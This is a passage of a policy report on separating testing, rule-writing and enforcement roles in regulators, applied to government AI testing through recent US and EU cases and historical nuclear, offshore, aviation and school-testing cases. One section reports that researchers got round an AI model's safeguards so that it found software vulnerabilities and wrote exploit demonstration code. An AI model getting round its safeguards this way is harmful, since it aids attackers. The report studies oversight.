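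A strict firewall also has drawbacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separated its commissioners from its staff even in initial licensing, where the Act did not require it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, two inquiries criticised the rule for cutting commissioners off from the people who knew most about safety. The Environmental Protection Agency tried a looser system for water permits, under which staff stayed neutral at the hearing and could then advise the agency's head. Opponents of a nuclear plant complained that neutral staff would not argue for the environment, but they lost in court.

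Congress separated these roles much more fully for workplace safety. Since 1970 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, has written standards, inspected workplaces and issued citations. Employers can dispute a citation before a separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, where OSHA argues its case like any other party. The president appoints the commission's three members with the Senate's consent.

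The split is incomplete because OSHA still writes the standards and does the inspecting. The Supreme Court also held in 1991 that when a standard is ambiguous, courts should defer to the Labor Department's reasonable reading over the commission's. A similar commission for AI would give developers a neutral place to appeal, but it would do little to expose a benchmark that was too easy, since no developer would appeal a pass. Small review bodies are also vulnerable to vacancies. From April 2023, the workplace commission went more than two years without enough members to decide cases.

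### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In the American decisions of 2026, the tester and the decision-maker were formally separate, and the testing seems to have mattered less than the politics.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model. Fable had heavy safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

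The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government seems to have published no test that would confirm or refute it.

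CAISI came late to the decision. Transformer, drawing on Politico's reporting, lists the officials who weighed in at the start, including Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. No one on the list is from CAISI, whose director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

CAISI had a larger role in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its findings hardly supported the ban. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's assessment, because the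 administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own.

Meanwhile, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, Fortune (2026) reported, and officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

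The test of the new classifier may have helped to end the controls, but so may the negotiations. The dates are equally consistent with both explanations, and nobody has published the reasoning for ending them.

Anthropic's promise to provide "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research" could create a new conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit evaluator, treats free computing from developers as a reason to doubt its own independence. The more the government's testing centre relied on Anthropic's computers, the harder it would be for the centre to displease the company.

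### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 to allow testing, so the results of that testing cannot have caused the delay. The first customers were about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives said they could not share how the White House was making its choices. Approving customers is also a different job from testing a model, because a benchmark score can show what GPT-5.6 can do but is little help in deciding which companies should have it.

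The wide release on July 9 did follow CAISI's tests. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is the best public evidence that government testing changed an American model in 2026, but it is thin, because Altman did not say what the changes were or whether a test had prompted them. He also had good reason to be polite to officials whose cooperation he would need for the next release.

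### What a developer could contest

Larkin had notice of the charges, a lawyer present, the prospect of a full hearing and a right to go to court afterwards, while neither AI company had comparable protections.

Anthropic at least faced an order, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on hearings and court review. Commerce regulations generally let a company appeal to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security. That was Kessler, one of the officials who had reportedly weighed in on the original decision. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, and perhaps argued that officials had exceeded their powers. However, it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, and it would have been without its best models while the case continued. Negotiating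 was the sensible choice, but it meant that no judge tested whether the controls were justified.

OpenAI had nothing to appeal. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide on their own releases. By that account, OpenAI could have ignored the request. But Tom's Hardware relays that Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. After what had just happened to Anthropic, OpenAI can hardly have felt free to refuse, yet an informal warning is not a decision that a court can review.

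The June executive order doesn't offer much more protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order never defines the "advanced cyber capabilities" that would make a model covered and sets no deadlines for answering developers. Because the benchmarks are classified, the firm adds, developers have little ability to challenge the result.

### The EU AI Office

Europe has nearly the opposite arrangement. A statute sets out the powers and the procedure is in writing, but one office holds most of the roles.

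The AI Office's rule-setting began with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Article 56 of the AI Act asks the Office to encourage and facilitate such codes. The Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, and hired outside contractors to help run the process. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says developers who sign and follow the code get a "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", in a statement reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

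In 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained about conflicts of interest in the process. They objected that developers had workshops with the drafters that other participants did not, and that consultancies supporting the process had business ties to large technology companies. Those worries are reasonable, but they concern access and don't show that a company got a particular clause weakened. Meta, one of the developers, refused to sign the code, saying it went beyond the Act.

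The powers to enforce the rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Article of the AI Act | What it provides | Use reported by early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | The AI Office facilitates codes of practice | Most of the relevant developers have signed the 2025 code |
| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the Office to a serious risk | None, but the panel has met |
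| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | First requests sent |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model, itself or through experts, and demand access | None |
| 93 | The Commission can request fixes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | None |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Office prefers to start with talks, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission used its first formal requests to ask selected developers how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.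 The last two questions directly concern developers' power over the people who test their models. The Commission did not name the companies.

An evaluation under Article 92 would be far more intrusive than anything the American centre can insist on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, whereas refusing the American centre only ends a voluntary arrangement.

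The same regulation has much stronger safeguards against outside experts' ties to developers than against conflicts of interest within the Commission. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or funding with any developer, and any contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert. But the rules on evaluations and on the right to be heard don't require the officials who run a test to stay out of the decision to fine, or the people who helped to produce the code to stay out of judging whether it works. If a developer followed the code faithfully and its model still proved dangerous, the Office would have to report that its own code had fallen short.

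The scientific panel is the main outside check. None of its 60 members may work for a developer or have a compromising contract with one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires their declarations of interest and, with exceptions for secrets, their opinions to be published. They can send the Office an alert about a model on their own initiative if a majority votes for it. This gives them much more freedom than members of NIST's consortium have.

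Still, the panel depends on the body it would have to criticise. The Commission appoints the panel's members for two-year terms that it can renew, and the AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which manages the members' conflicts of interest. The Commission can also hire members as evaluators, though it must then relieve them of any panel task that the work would compromise. The brief of the Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

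Limited staff may matter just as much. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation to expand to at least 160 staff by 2030. An office with few testers of its own will rely on what developers tell it.

### Review by the EU courts

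European human rights law also lets one authority investigate and punish, but relies on later review by a court. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine from a competition authority that had done both, because a court could re-examine the whole decision. Article 101 of the AI Act follows that approach by giving the EU's Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

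Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The developer gets the documents that the findings mention, but only named outside lawyers and experts may see the rest of the file without redactions. The right of access does not cover the Commission's or the scientific panel's internal papers, so a developer disputing a test might never learn that a panel member had privately doubted the method. When the regulation was still a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence, while the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, welcomed the draft's legal certainty.

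Timing is a bigger problem for developers than access to the file. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. That could cost a large developer more than a fine. The developer can ask the EU courts to annul the order, but the order normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it, and judges tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. Cases often take years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

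Outsiders who think a test was too easy will get little help from the courts, because EU law makes it hard for members of the public to challenge a decision that isn't addressed to them. The regulation makes one small allowance. If a company that builds products on somebody else's model complains about that model and the Commission then opens proceedings, it must hear the company before closing the case.

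## What happened when other regulators held several roles

Government testing of AI models began only in 2023, so nobody knows how holding several roles for decades would affect a testing office. Regulators of nuclear power, offshore drilling, aviation and school tests have existed for decades. Most lost a role at some point, usually after an accident embarrassed the government, and auditors and commissions of inquiry then examined what the change achieved.

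### Promoting and policing nuclear power

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not combine them. Both men wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has some interest in a poor verdict on the old agency, but they are fairly generous to the AEC and credit it with careful rules and conservative assumptions. They think its officials were readier to assume that safety questions would be solved than that anyone would build reactors.

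In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with this design than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC kept the panel's report to itself.

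In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed what the experts had concluded. Congress's atomic energy committee asked for the report, but the AEC would provide a copy only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also turned down the governor of Michigan's request for the report. On August 2 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against.

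The majority had a technical case, because the AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the panel and the company had promised further tests. But Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, and explained that waiting might delay an important programme. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant. The accident only weakly supports the panel's doubts, because nobody was hurt and the panel had not predicted that particular fault.

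Congress considered splitting the agency after this dispute. The committee's staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress left the roles combined but established the expert panel by law, made its reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because the committee's chairman had attached them to an insurance bill that the agency badly wanted.

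### The accident study that the AEC withheld

The new publication rule covered the panel's reports on licences, but the AEC's most damaging secret of the next decade was one of its own studies. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Critics of nuclear power often quoted those figures, and in 1964 the AEC began an update. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the new figures were worse, simply because reactors had grown larger.

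The AEC hoped to soften them by showing how unlikely such an accident was. One contractor, working from scanty operating data, put the upper limit at one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that could mean two a year. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought these last estimates useless, and the AEC published none of this work.

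The AEC withheld its estimate of deaths as well as the probabilities. It had a respectable reason to withhold the probabilities, which differed wildly, but the estimate of deaths did not depend on them. The AEC refused requests from antinuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, whom it promised a new study instead. It released the estimate in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. The AEC had kept a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths from the public for about eight years.

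The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the promised study to supersede the earlier ones. It hired an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the odds and the consequences of a reactor accident. According to a notebook of internal arguments kept by staff member Tom Murley, James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The commissioners at first restricted the work on consequences, but they dropped the restriction in May 1973, once Rasmussen had given them a rough early estimate that a serious accident was a one-in-a-million event.

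His draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times higher than the figure that had persuaded the commissioners. It also traced most of the risk to small leaks and human error, which the AEC had largely neglected. The AEC had strong reasons to want reassurance, yet it commissioned and published a study that partly contradicted the agency's own view. The commissioners probably could not have stopped the study by then, because nearly 60 experts were involved and Congress expected a result. Still, the case is evidence that a conflicted body does not always get the answer it wants.

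At Ramey's urging, the study's summary compared the risks of reactors with those of cars and aeroplanes, although the figures for reactors were far less certain. The NRC, which had not commissioned the study, withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

### The NRC after the split

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but that was only part of the reason for dividing it. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster. In 1974 Congress gave the AEC's research and development work to one agency and its safety work to the NRC. The NRC opened in January 1975 and did the same licensing and rule-writing that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades.

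Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found in its 1979 report that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Officials could label a problem "generic", meaning common to many plants, and so license a plant without solving it. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new standards to old reactors, relied heavily on the industry's own records and seldom imposed fines. It had licensed the damaged reactor 13 months before the accident with several safety questions still open.

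The commission did not blame all this on the AEC's legacy. It also described poor management, inspectors who did not understand their manual and commissioners who were unsure of their own role, and some of those faults might have appeared in any new agency. The commission wanted a single administrator from outside the agency who could bring in new staff. Carter instead kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

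The separation of promotion from safety has also weakened. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to add to its mission statement that licensing should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to weigh those benefits alongside safety in its decisions. Both measures bring a promotional aim back into a body that Congress created to be free of one, though neither gives the NRC the AEC's job of building up an industry.

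### Offshore drilling

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the American seabed to oil companies and collected the royalties. It also reviewed environmental effects, approved permits and inspected rigs. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill of more than four million barrels of oil.

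The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up, traced the immediate causes of the spill to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also criticised the regulator, the Minerals Management Service. In a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, it said the agency had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation. Pressure to raise revenue and issue permits quickly had pushed the agency to favour production.

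Two of the commission's examples show how hard it is to tell such an incentive from outside pressure. MMS tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented system for managing safety, but it adopted the rule only in September 2010, after the spill. It also proposed that companies report more data on offshore incidents, but the White House budget office blocked the plan after the industry complained about cost. In both cases MMS wanted the stricter rule but yielded to outside pressure. Companies still seem to have left many injuries out of the record, since the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate.

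Interior Secretary Ken Salazar moved royalty collection to a separate office in 2010. In October 2011 he divided the rest of the agency into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The commission had wanted an independent safety agency inside the department. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported its co-chairs' complaint that leasing and safety officials still answered to the same senior official after the first stage of the split.

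*Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies written before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. BSEE had also undone a safeguard from 2011, when it made environmental staff in the regions report to a division chief at headquarters so that regional managers could not sideline them. In February 2015 it put those staff back under the regional directors, and the auditors found nothing in the bureau's planning documents to explain the change. GAO told Congress in 2017 that staff shortages were also preventing BSEE from meeting its environmental duties.

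A more favorable review of BSEE, by the National Academy of Public Administration (2017), appeared that same month (Bailey, 2017, *Differing views on BSEE performance*). It recommended ways to build on the progress BSEE had already made, while GAO thought the bureau's leaders were insufficiently committed to reform. BSEE had hired the academy but not GAO. The two teams had different briefs, so the contrast does not prove that being hired by BSEE influenced the academy's conclusions, but it is what one would expect if bodies tend to choose friendly reviewers.

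By 2021 a programme of more than 180 changes had persuaded GAO to take the restructuring off its list of high-risk government activities, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. The improvement took about a decade and came from new procedures and management attention long after the split. But GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2021) found that BSEE did not check whether companies had cleaned and buried the pipelines they left on the seabed. Three years later, more than three-quarters of the disused wells and platforms in the Gulf were overdue for removal, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024), an account of another audit.

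In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put most of the old agency back together with an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reunites leasing and safety in one bureau. Burgum argues that the split duplicated management and computer systems, and that the spill's root causes lay mainly with companies, not with how MMS was organised. His account of the spill matches the commission's on the immediate causes but leaves out its criticism of MMS. The safety rules written since 2010 stay in force, and the new director has nine months to settle the bureau's structure, including clear lines of authority for safety.

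Former investigators of the spill-era regulators have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate the plan (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). It is much too early to see any effect on safety. Burgum kept royalty collection separate, expressly to avoid a conflict of interest, so both sides agree at least that safety inspectors should not also collect the money from drilling.

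### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines and reviewed the agency's work, so Japan formally had a second check on nuclear safety.

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but did not order the company to act. The commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

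Review by a second body, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, had not helped. Under the commission's guidelines, designers did not need to consider a long loss of power. Papers that came to light in 2012 showed that a working group had examined this rule two decades earlier and had asked the utilities to help write the justification for keeping it. This was capture by industry in a body that did not itself promote nuclear power.

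In September 2012 Japan abolished both bodies and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners, under the Environment Ministry. Every reactor had to meet new standards before it could restart. Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the authority's independence and openness in 2016, but thought it needed better inspections and more skilled staff. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor at Tsuruga.

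The independence of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has had limits. In 2022 it emerged that its officials had met privately with industry ministry officials while the ministry was planning to let reactors run for more than 60 years. In February 2023 the authority's commissioners, who normally decide by consensus, approved the matching change to the safety rules by four votes to one.

### Aviation

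The United States has separated roles in aviation twice, once for crash investigators and once for the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A crash may call the FAA's rules and approvals into question. Congress took the board out of the department from April 1975, reasoning that investigators could not do their job properly unless they were wholly separate from the agencies they might have to criticise.

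The NTSB can publish what it finds but cannot order anyone to act. In 1972, while it was still in the department, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, make them voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The board later became independent of the department, but it did not gain the power to order changes.

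The FAA had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as to keep it safe. In 1996, months after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote the industry. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or work, so the amendment changed little beyond the law's wording.

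Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. A House committee's Democratic majority reported in 2020 that some of these employees knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay with catastrophic results, and that nobody appeared to have told the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

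The conflict came from letting a company's own staff check the company's product, so removing the promotional duty could not have prevented it. The independent NTSB found a flaw in the standard itself, but only after both crashes. In September 2019 it published its criticism of an assumption that the FAA's certification guidance allowed, that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault whatever other alarms were sounding.

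A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and to protect them from pressure. Reviewers appointed under the law reported in February 2024 that some Boeing staff still hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing and also faulted the FAA's oversight.

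### School tests and the dismissed evaluators

The National Assessment of Educational Progress measures what American pupils know. Since 1988 a governing board has set policy for it, and a statistical agency, the National Center for Education Statistics, has run it. The board also sets the achievement levels, the scores that count as "basic", "proficient" and "advanced". This is much like choosing the threshold for an AI test, and the board does it without running the assessment.

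In 1990 the board hired three evaluation experts, Daniel Stufflebeam, Richard Jaeger and Michael Scriven, to review how it was setting the first levels, for mathematics. Stufflebeam led the team. Their contract was worth $11,000, and the board paid them another $7,000 to continue after it expired. *NAEP Board Fires Researchers Critical of Standards Process* (Rothman, 1991) reports that the team's draft final report found some strengths but judged the process "insufficiently tested and validated, politically dominated, and of questionable credibility". The draft advised using the levels with caution, if at all, and not as a baseline for measuring progress. It also urged Congress to put more technical experts on the board.

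The board ended the contract. Its officials called the draft too flawed to save, accused the team of bias and issued a 22-page rebuttal. They were especially angry that the researchers had sent the draft to congressional aides and a state governor as well as technical reviewers. The board's executive director, Roy Truby, said the researchers had never believed in achievement levels. Jaeger replied that the board was trying "to kill the messenger".

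Truby denied suppressing the work and offered the draft, with the rebuttal, to anyone interested. He had little to gain from withholding it, because the people who mattered already had copies. The step that the board condemned as political made the report impossible to suppress. By contrast, the public learned of NIST's unpublished study only when a magazine revealed it.

Who was right about the levels is a separate question. The board may have had fair complaints about the draft's accuracy, and it set the levels again in 1992. But auditors who examined the dispute for a House committee reported in 1993 that the board's approach invited misleading interpretations. A National Academy of Education panel also criticised the levels that year, and a National Academy of Sciences committee called the method fundamentally flawed in 1999. The National Academies were less critical in 2016. They found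 that the board had documented its 1992 procedures well, but still asked for more evidence that the levels meant what the board intended.

Congress responded in the 1990s by keeping the levels on a trial basis until the head of the statistical agency, rather than the board, found them valid. The agency still advised readers of its 2022 results to interpret the levels with caution, as the dismissed evaluators had recommended 31 years earlier. The board kept the levels, which have become the usual way to report results.

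Stufflebeam (2000), in *Lessons in contracting for evaluation*, drew lessons from the affair about how evaluators can reduce the risk that a client will subvert their work. He was a party to the dispute, but whoever was right about the draft, a reviewer needs written protection from the start if the reviewed body can dismiss them before the final report.

### What changed when governments divided the roles

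| Case | Roles combined | What exposed the problem | Reform | What later reviews found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Promoting reactors, writing the rules, licensing, holding safety studies | The 1956 breeder permit and the withheld accident study | Publication rules in 1957, split in 1974 | Promotional attitudes and weak inspection persisted in 1979 |
| US offshore drilling | Leasing, collecting royalties, permits, inspection | The Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 | Split in 2010–2011, partly reversed in 2026 | Old procedures in 2016, restructuring judged complete in 2021, other gaps since |
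| Japanese nuclear power | Safety regulation inside the ministry that promoted reactors | The Fukushima disaster in 2011 | New regulator under another ministry in 2012 | More independence, a shortage of skills, contacts with the old ministry |
| US crash investigation | Investigation and regulation in one department | Congressional concern about independence | Independent board from 1975 | Can criticise the regulator openly but not compel it |
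| US aviation regulation | Promoting aviation and policing its safety | The ValuJet crash in 1996 | Promotional duty removed in 1996 | The 737 MAX crashes exposed reliance on the manufacturer's staff |
| US school testing | Setting achievement levels and commissioning the review of them | Dismissal of the evaluators in 1991 | Statistical agency's head decides whether the levels are valid | Levels still on trial in 2022 |

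The main benefit of separating these roles was greater freedom to criticise. The NRC could disown a summary that the AEC had wanted, the NTSB could fault the FAA's guidance, and Japan's new authority could refuse a restart, because none of them had to contradict its own earlier work or an employer that promoted the industry. An AI testing office that judges its own benchmarks lacks this independence.

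Dividing an agency did not give the new agency better staff or procedures. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulators, and BSEE kept using investigation policies written before the spill. Dividing agencies also did not end regulators' dependence on companies for information. The NRC relied on the industry's records and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees, much as AI testers rely on developers for access to their models. Moving CAISI's standards work elsewhere would not change that dependence.

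The split also has to separate the roles that conflict. Congress had already separated the governing board from the agency that ran the school tests, but the board still commissioned the review of its own levels, and the trouble arose there. The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation but kept its arrangement with Boeing.

A split made by order is also easier to undo than one made by law. One Interior Secretary divided the offshore regulator by order and another reunited most of it the same way, while the NRC, which was separated by law, has stayed separate for over 50 years. Executive decisions placed the government's AI testing centre in NIST and set its mandate, so officials could combine or separate its roles just as quickly.

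Reorganisation did little to make the hidden documents public. Commissioner Murray revealed the experts' doubts about the breeder reactor, the threat of a lawsuit led to the release of the accident study, and the school evaluators had circulated their own draft. The 1957 law addressed secrecy more directly by requiring the AEC to publish its expert panel's reports on licences, and it left the AEC's other roles unchanged. That law may be a more relevant model than the 1974 division of the AEC for an office whose main conflict concerns its record.

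### How much the accidents prove

These histories are weak evidence that combined roles cause disasters. Commissions of inquiry study regulators after accidents, so regulators that combined roles for decades without an accident rarely get the same attention. The American nuclear industry had its worst accident after the government separated nuclear regulation from promotion, and the 737 MAX crashes came more than 20 years after the FAA lost its duty to promote aviation.

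The reforms are just as hard to assess. Governments that split a regulator after a disaster usually also write new rules, spend more money and frighten companies, and any of those could make the industry safer. Disasters are also so rare that several years without one are weak evidence that a reform worked. If a serious accident happens once every 20 years on average and the reform does nothing to change that, the chance of ten years without one is still e^(−10/20), or about 61%.

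Evidence about single decisions is more persuasive because it can show another interest influencing a regulator without relying on an accident. Murley's notebook records a commissioner opposing research because of what it might show. Vance's remarks in 1956 linked a permit to the progress of a favoured programme. Both show officials letting another mission influence a judgement about safety, though neither is evidence of how many accidents followed, if any. To find out whether the same thing happens in AI testing, researchers would need comparable papers, such as drafts, emails and meeting notes, from the offices that run the tests.

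## The case for one body, and the safeguards it would need

Worry about recruitment counted against splitting the Atomic Energy Commission in 1957. It is probably a stronger objection in AI testing, where there are fewer experts and the companies they would be checking pay much better.

### The arguments for combining the roles

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can evaluate AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a person, CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, unchanged since 2024, would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Splitting that sum among three offices would give each about 13 people, including any lawyers and security officers.

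*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, suggests that a jurisdiction as large as the United States may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. By either estimate, CAISI is too small for the work it already has, and dividing it would make each part even smaller.

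But the shortage is of people who can test models. Logging a report or checking it for trade secrets takes much more common skills. The shortage is therefore a good reason to let the same experts write the methods and run the tests, but not to let them or their superiors choose what the public sees. Kratsios also wants experts to come to the government for "tours of duty". Many would presumably come from AI companies and return to them, so a combined body would give the companies' future employees a say in the rules as well as the tests.

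The need for secrecy also favours a government tester. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the evaluators need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know what useful help would look like. But this doesn't show that one office should hold all the roles. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes a taskforce through which evaluators from several agencies already take part in CAISI's tests, including classified ones. If those agencies can share secrets for testing, a separate reviewer with cleared staff could presumably receive them too.

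People who run tests also learn where their methods fail. CAISI, for example, compared costs more carefully in its report on DeepSeek V4 than in its first DeepSeek evaluation. A standards office that never ran a test might have taken longer to find a better method. However, outsiders had criticised the first comparison before the V4 report, so publishing it may have helped as much as running it.

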